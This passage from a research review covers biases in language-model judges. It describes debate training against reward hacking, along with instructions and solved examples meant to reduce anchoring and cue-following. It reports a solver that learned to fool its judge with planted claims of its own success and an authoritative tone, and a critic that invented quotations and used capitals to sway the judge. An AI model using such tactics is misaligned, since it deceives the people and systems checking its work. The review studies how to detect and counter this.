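Carro and colleagues found that weaker model judges mostly gained little from reading a debate. Training the debaters is a harder test for a judge, because they learn what works on that particular judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker Gemini judge as the reward. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution.

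Without a critic, the solver learned to impersonate the judge by inserting remarks about its own success. By 60 percent of the way through training, almost every solution contained such remarks. The solver also adopted an authoritative tone. The judge accepted more wrong answers, and its written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

The judge's weights never changed, so something in the solutions must have shortened its evaluations. This looks like the early stopping that the sufficiency principle suggests for polished text. The solutions may instead have become easier to summarise, in which case shorter evaluations need not mean less scrutiny. Either way, the length of a judge's reasoning depends partly on what it reads, which a system under training can influence.

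With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and the solver's best accuracy was 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without one. The judge now worked through the solution and the criticism step by step.

Kenton and colleagues then turned off the judge's reasoning and limited its reply to fewer than 50 words. With a critic present, this judge was much less reliable than the standard one. It was easily swayed by the critic, which invented quotations, claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and put its accusations in bold and capitals. When the solver could answer the critic, final accuracy came close to what the standard judge reached without a rebuttal.

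This is the best evidence that a judge's reasoning matters in debate, but it doesn't isolate an effect on cues, because a judge that can't redo the mathematics will struggle with both cues, such as capital letters, and false evidence, such as an invented quotation. The standard judge had weaknesses too. In early trials without a word limit, the critic learned to win almost every time by writing at length.

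### Making the judge state the cue

Kraishan also tried a simpler remedy than more reasoning. For the anchoring decisions, he added one line telling the model to restate every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell on all five decisions, by an average of 0.015 from about 0.16 (p = .057).

One of Kraishan's tests, a sign test, counts only whether each result went up or down. All five decisions went in the same direction, which gives a two-sided p of 2/32, or about .063, the lowest possible with five decisions. The larger problem is that the instruction removed less than a tenth of the anchoring. Two of the seven models didn't improve. Kraishan contrasts the instruction's effect with the failure of extra reasoning, but he didn't test the two against each other, and a fall of 0.015 would be hard to detect in his analysis of reasoning length.

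A judge can mention a cue and still be swayed by it. In the follow-up to *The Silent Judge*, one model mentioned the date labels in more than half of its reasons and still followed them. Some agents that Brown and colleagues tested wrote down the right conclusion and then deferred to the false expert. An instruction may have to specify how the judge should treat the cue, as well as draw attention to it.

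Wang and colleagues tried three remedies of this kind. In the first, they warned the judge about majorities, experts, order and irrelevant details. In the second, they only told it to check its reasoning for bias. In the third, they gave it five solved examples in which a cue pointed to the wrong answer. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, on one collection of preference pairs and on the chemistry questions.

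| | False majority, preferences | False majority, chemistry | False authority, preferences | False authority, chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific warning | +19 | −2 | +2 | +14 |
| General check for bias | +10 | +8 | +1 | +16 |
| Solved examples | +27 | +4 | +14 | +12 |

In the tests of order, none of the remedies changed average accuracy by more than five points. The general check raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy by 11 points against the false majority in chemistry and by 9 against the false authority, so a reasoning model may benefit from an instruction that doesn't name the cue.

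The gain of 27 points is probably misleading. The false majority always supported the wrong answer, both in the examples and in the test. With the examples, the judges were right 74 percent of the time, better than the 64 percent they managed with no false majority. They may have learned a new shortcut, rejecting whatever the majority preferred, which would fail when the majority was right.

The distraction test avoids this problem because the irrelevant sentence accompanied the better response in some prompts and the worse response in others. Llama 3.3 was right 45 percent of the time when the sentence was attached to the better response and 73 percent when it was attached to the worse one, so it was avoiding the response with the distraction. After the solved examples, the figures were 59 and 58 percent. The cue effect had vanished, while average accuracy stayed at about 59 percent. In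 the formula, c fell to roughly zero and q didn't change, which none of the experiments with longer reasoning showed. This result comes from one model on one dataset, and the same examples had less clear effects on GPT-4o and other models.

Warnings had mixed results elsewhere. Lukassen and colleagues told every judge to ignore the order and length of the answers and the names of the assistants, but all eight decision models still changed verdicts when the order changed. Kapetanovic and colleagues found that a warning to disregard earlier scores didn't reduce anchoring in their numerical test, though it improved accuracy on a company's classification data.

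For the two medicines, an organiser could ask the model judge to write down that Answer B lists references, then state whether it has opened them and what they report about the combination. Writing down that the references exist resembles Kraishan's instruction and would probably do little alone. The second request gives the judge something to check, if it can access the articles. The organiser could test the instruction by attaching the references to the right answer in half the test pairs and to the wrong answer in the rest, so that a judge can't succeed simply by distrusting references.
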